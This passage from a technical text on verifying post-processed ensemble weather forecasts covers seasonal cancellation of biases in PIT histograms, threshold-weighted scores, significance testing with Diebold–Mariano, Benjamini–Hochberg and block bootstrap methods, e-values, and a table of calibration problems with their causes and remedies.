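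Mapping these numbers helps to find the causes of poor scores. If the stations with a negative skill score all lie along a coast, the global fit probably lacks a correction for coastal sites. If one station scores badly while its neighbours score well, its site may be unusual or its instrument faulty. Maps of each fit's gain over the raw ensemble and of the difference between the two fits are particularly useful.

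Schulz and Lerch mapped the best method at each station, with larger points where more of its differences from other types of method were statistically significant. Points tended to be smaller where a separately fitted model was best than where a shared network was. Separate fits may therefore have done best at some stations by chance, although most of these stations are in mountains or near coasts, where a separate fit could plausibly do better.

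### Results by season and by threshold

Errors can cancel over time as well as between stations. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that a full-year PIT histogram can be nearly flat if the bias changes direction halfway through the year, and they found such effects in real forecasts.

Suppose that a station's forecasts are 1 °C too high in winter and 1 °C too low in summer, with an error standard deviation of 1.5 °C around each bias. A fit to the whole year gives a forecast standard deviation of 1.80 °C. In winter, 37% of PIT values fall in the lowest fifth and 5% in the highest, and in summer these percentages are reversed. Over the whole year, each outer fifth contains 21%, close to the 20% expected from a calibrated forecast. The 66.7% interval still contains 66% of observations in each season, because its extra width compensates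 for the bias. The problem is visible only in the histograms or mean errors for each season.

The data can also be divided by the forecast, for example into days with a high and a low ensemble mean. This helps separate two problems that can each cause a U-shaped histogram, too little spread and a bias that depends on the situation (*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, 2001). If forecasts are too low on warm days and too high on cold days, the slope $b$ is too small, and widening the forecasts would be the wrong remedy.

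Dividing the data by the observation, however, makes good forecasts look bad. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, where the day's state and the remaining error both have a variance of 1, a perfect forecast is on average only 1.5 °C above normal when the observation is 3 °C above normal. When Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen scored only the cases with the highest 2.5% of observations, a forecast with the wrong shape and a far too heavy tail scored best. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) instead suggests a histogram for the cases with a high forecast probability of extremes, because a forecaster can select those cases before knowing the outcome.

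Brier scores at several thresholds focus on strong winds or heavy rain while still using all cases. A threshold-weighted CRPS does the same over a range of values by multiplying the squared difference in the CRPS integral by a weight, such as 1 above 15 m/s and 0 below.

Schulz and Lerch compared their Brier scores with those of a climatological forecast that they built separately for each station, hour and time of year, which avoids the two-island problem. Above 25 m/s, the raw ensemble was no better than this climatology. All their corrected forecasts still beat it, though by less above 30 m/s. Such results are based on few events. If gusts above 25 m/s occur on one day in 200 at a station, a test year contains about two, so high thresholds need data pooled from several similar stations.

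### Testing whether a difference is real

The standard test for two forecasts at one station is the Diebold–Mariano test. Let $D_t$ be the difference between their CRPS values on day $t$, with mean $\bar D$ over $n$ days. The test statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar D}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $k$ is the lead time in days, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ their covariance $j$ days apart. If both forecasts are equally good, the statistic is roughly standard normal, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

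In an example with two-day forecasts over 365 days, the mean difference is 0.04 °C, the standard deviation is 0.3 °C and the correlation between successive days is 0.4. Ignoring the correlation gives a statistic of 2.55. Including it raises $\hat\sigma$ from 0.30 to 0.40 °C and lowers the statistic to 1.90, so the difference is no longer significant. The sum stops at lag $k-1$ because the errors of ideal forecasts are uncorrelated at longer lags. A longer sum is often safer because the errors of real forecasts can still be correlated there.

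If there were no real difference at any of 500 stations, about 25 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and declares the first $i$ results significant. For five stations with p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.026, 0.043 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Three differences are significant, compared with four without the correction.

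Schulz and Lerch applied this procedure to every combination of station and lead time. Boosted EMOS and the regression forest had almost the same average CRPS, but boosted EMOS was significantly better in 33% of the combinations and the forest in 35%. A test of the network average alone would have missed most of these differences.

For a difference averaged over all stations, the number of station-days greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. With 500 stations, 365 days and a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, treating all 182,500 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.0014 °C. A correlation of only 0.03 between stations on the same day quadruples the standard error, and correlation between days increases it further.

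A block bootstrap allows for both:

1. Average the score difference over all stations for each day.
2. Pick a random day and copy it with the days that follow, for a block of random length.
3. Add further blocks until the new series is as long as the original, and calculate its mean.
4. Repeat this many times. The standard deviation of the means estimates the standard error.

Averaging over stations before resampling preserves the correlation between them, and resampling days in blocks preserves most of the correlation between days. Baran and Lakatos used 2,000 bootstrap samples for their skill scores, with an average block length proportional to the cube root of the length of the series (about 6 for their 262 days). The resulting interval covers uncertainty from the weather in the test period but not from the choice of stations. To generalise to other places, a forecaster would have to resample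 stations too.

A chi-square test checks whether a histogram is flat by comparing its bin counts with equal counts, but the usual form of the test requires independent cases. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* advises using only cases far enough apart in time and space. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) describes an alternative test that uses all the days and adjusts for correlation between the ranks.

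Neither solves the problem of cancelling errors. In the three-station example with five bins, the test would need about 2,500 independent cases to have an 80% chance of rejecting the pooled histogram. At one of the biased stations, roughly a dozen would be enough.

These tests assume a test period of fixed length. Someone who repeats them every week and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. Arnold and colleagues avoid this with e-values, which work like bets against calibration. Each day, the forecaster chooses a density on the interval from 0 to 1 before the observation arrives, and evaluates it at the PIT value afterward. The running product of these values tends not to grow if the forecasts are calibrated. Once it exceeds 20, the forecaster can reject calibration at the 5% level, regardless of how many times they have checked.

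For example, the density $1.5-z$ favors low PIT values and $0.5+z$ favors high ones, so averaging their two running products tests for both. At the station with forecasts 2 °C too high, this average would pass 20 after about 16 independent days. The simple product is valid for one-day forecasts. At longer lead times, successive forecasts overlap and the method needs an adjustment.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

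Low coverage at one station is usually caused by an uncorrected bias in a global fit, but more often by a short record in a station-specific fit.

| Fit | Symptom on test days | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | PIT histograms slope in opposite directions at different stations, while the pooled one is nearly flat | Biases differ between stations | Separate intercepts, station predictors or a station-specific fit |
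| Global | Domes at some stations and U shapes at others, with little bias | Error size differs between stations | Separate variance constant $c$, or groups of stations with similar errors |
| Global | Too low on a station's warm days and too high on its cold days | Slope $b$ distorted by differences between stations | Subtract station averages before fitting, or use standardised anomalies |
| Global | Worse than the raw ensemble at a few stations | Raw forecasts there did not need the average correction | Weighted compromise with the station's own estimate |
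| Station-specific | Intervals too narrow at most stations, but not on the training days | Overfitting to a short record | Longer window, fewer coefficients, pooling with similar stations, or a larger forecast variance |
| Station-specific | Coefficients jump from day to day, with occasional very poor scores | Too few cases or a failed search | New starting values, or the last valid or global coefficients |
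| Station-specific | Sudden bias at one station only | Instrument moved or site changed | Restart from the global fit and add data from the new site |
| Both | Sudden bias at many stations on the same day | Weather model upgrade | Reforecasts, or a new intercept and variance from recent data |
| Both | Histograms slope in opposite directions in winter and summer | Seasonal bias | Seasonal coefficients or training data from the same season |
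| Both | Hump in the middle and too many observations in the outermost bins | Tails of the distribution too light | Student's t or logistic distribution |
| Both | Good CRPS but poor Brier scores at high thresholds | Light upper tail or too few extreme cases in training | Heavier-tailed distribution, longer record or pooled data |

Several problems often occur together, and bias is the first to correct because it distorts both the coverage and the shape of the histogram. In the three-station example, removing the biases and then refitting the variance corrects the width at all three stations, whereas adjusting the width first would leave the forecasts at two of them off-centre.
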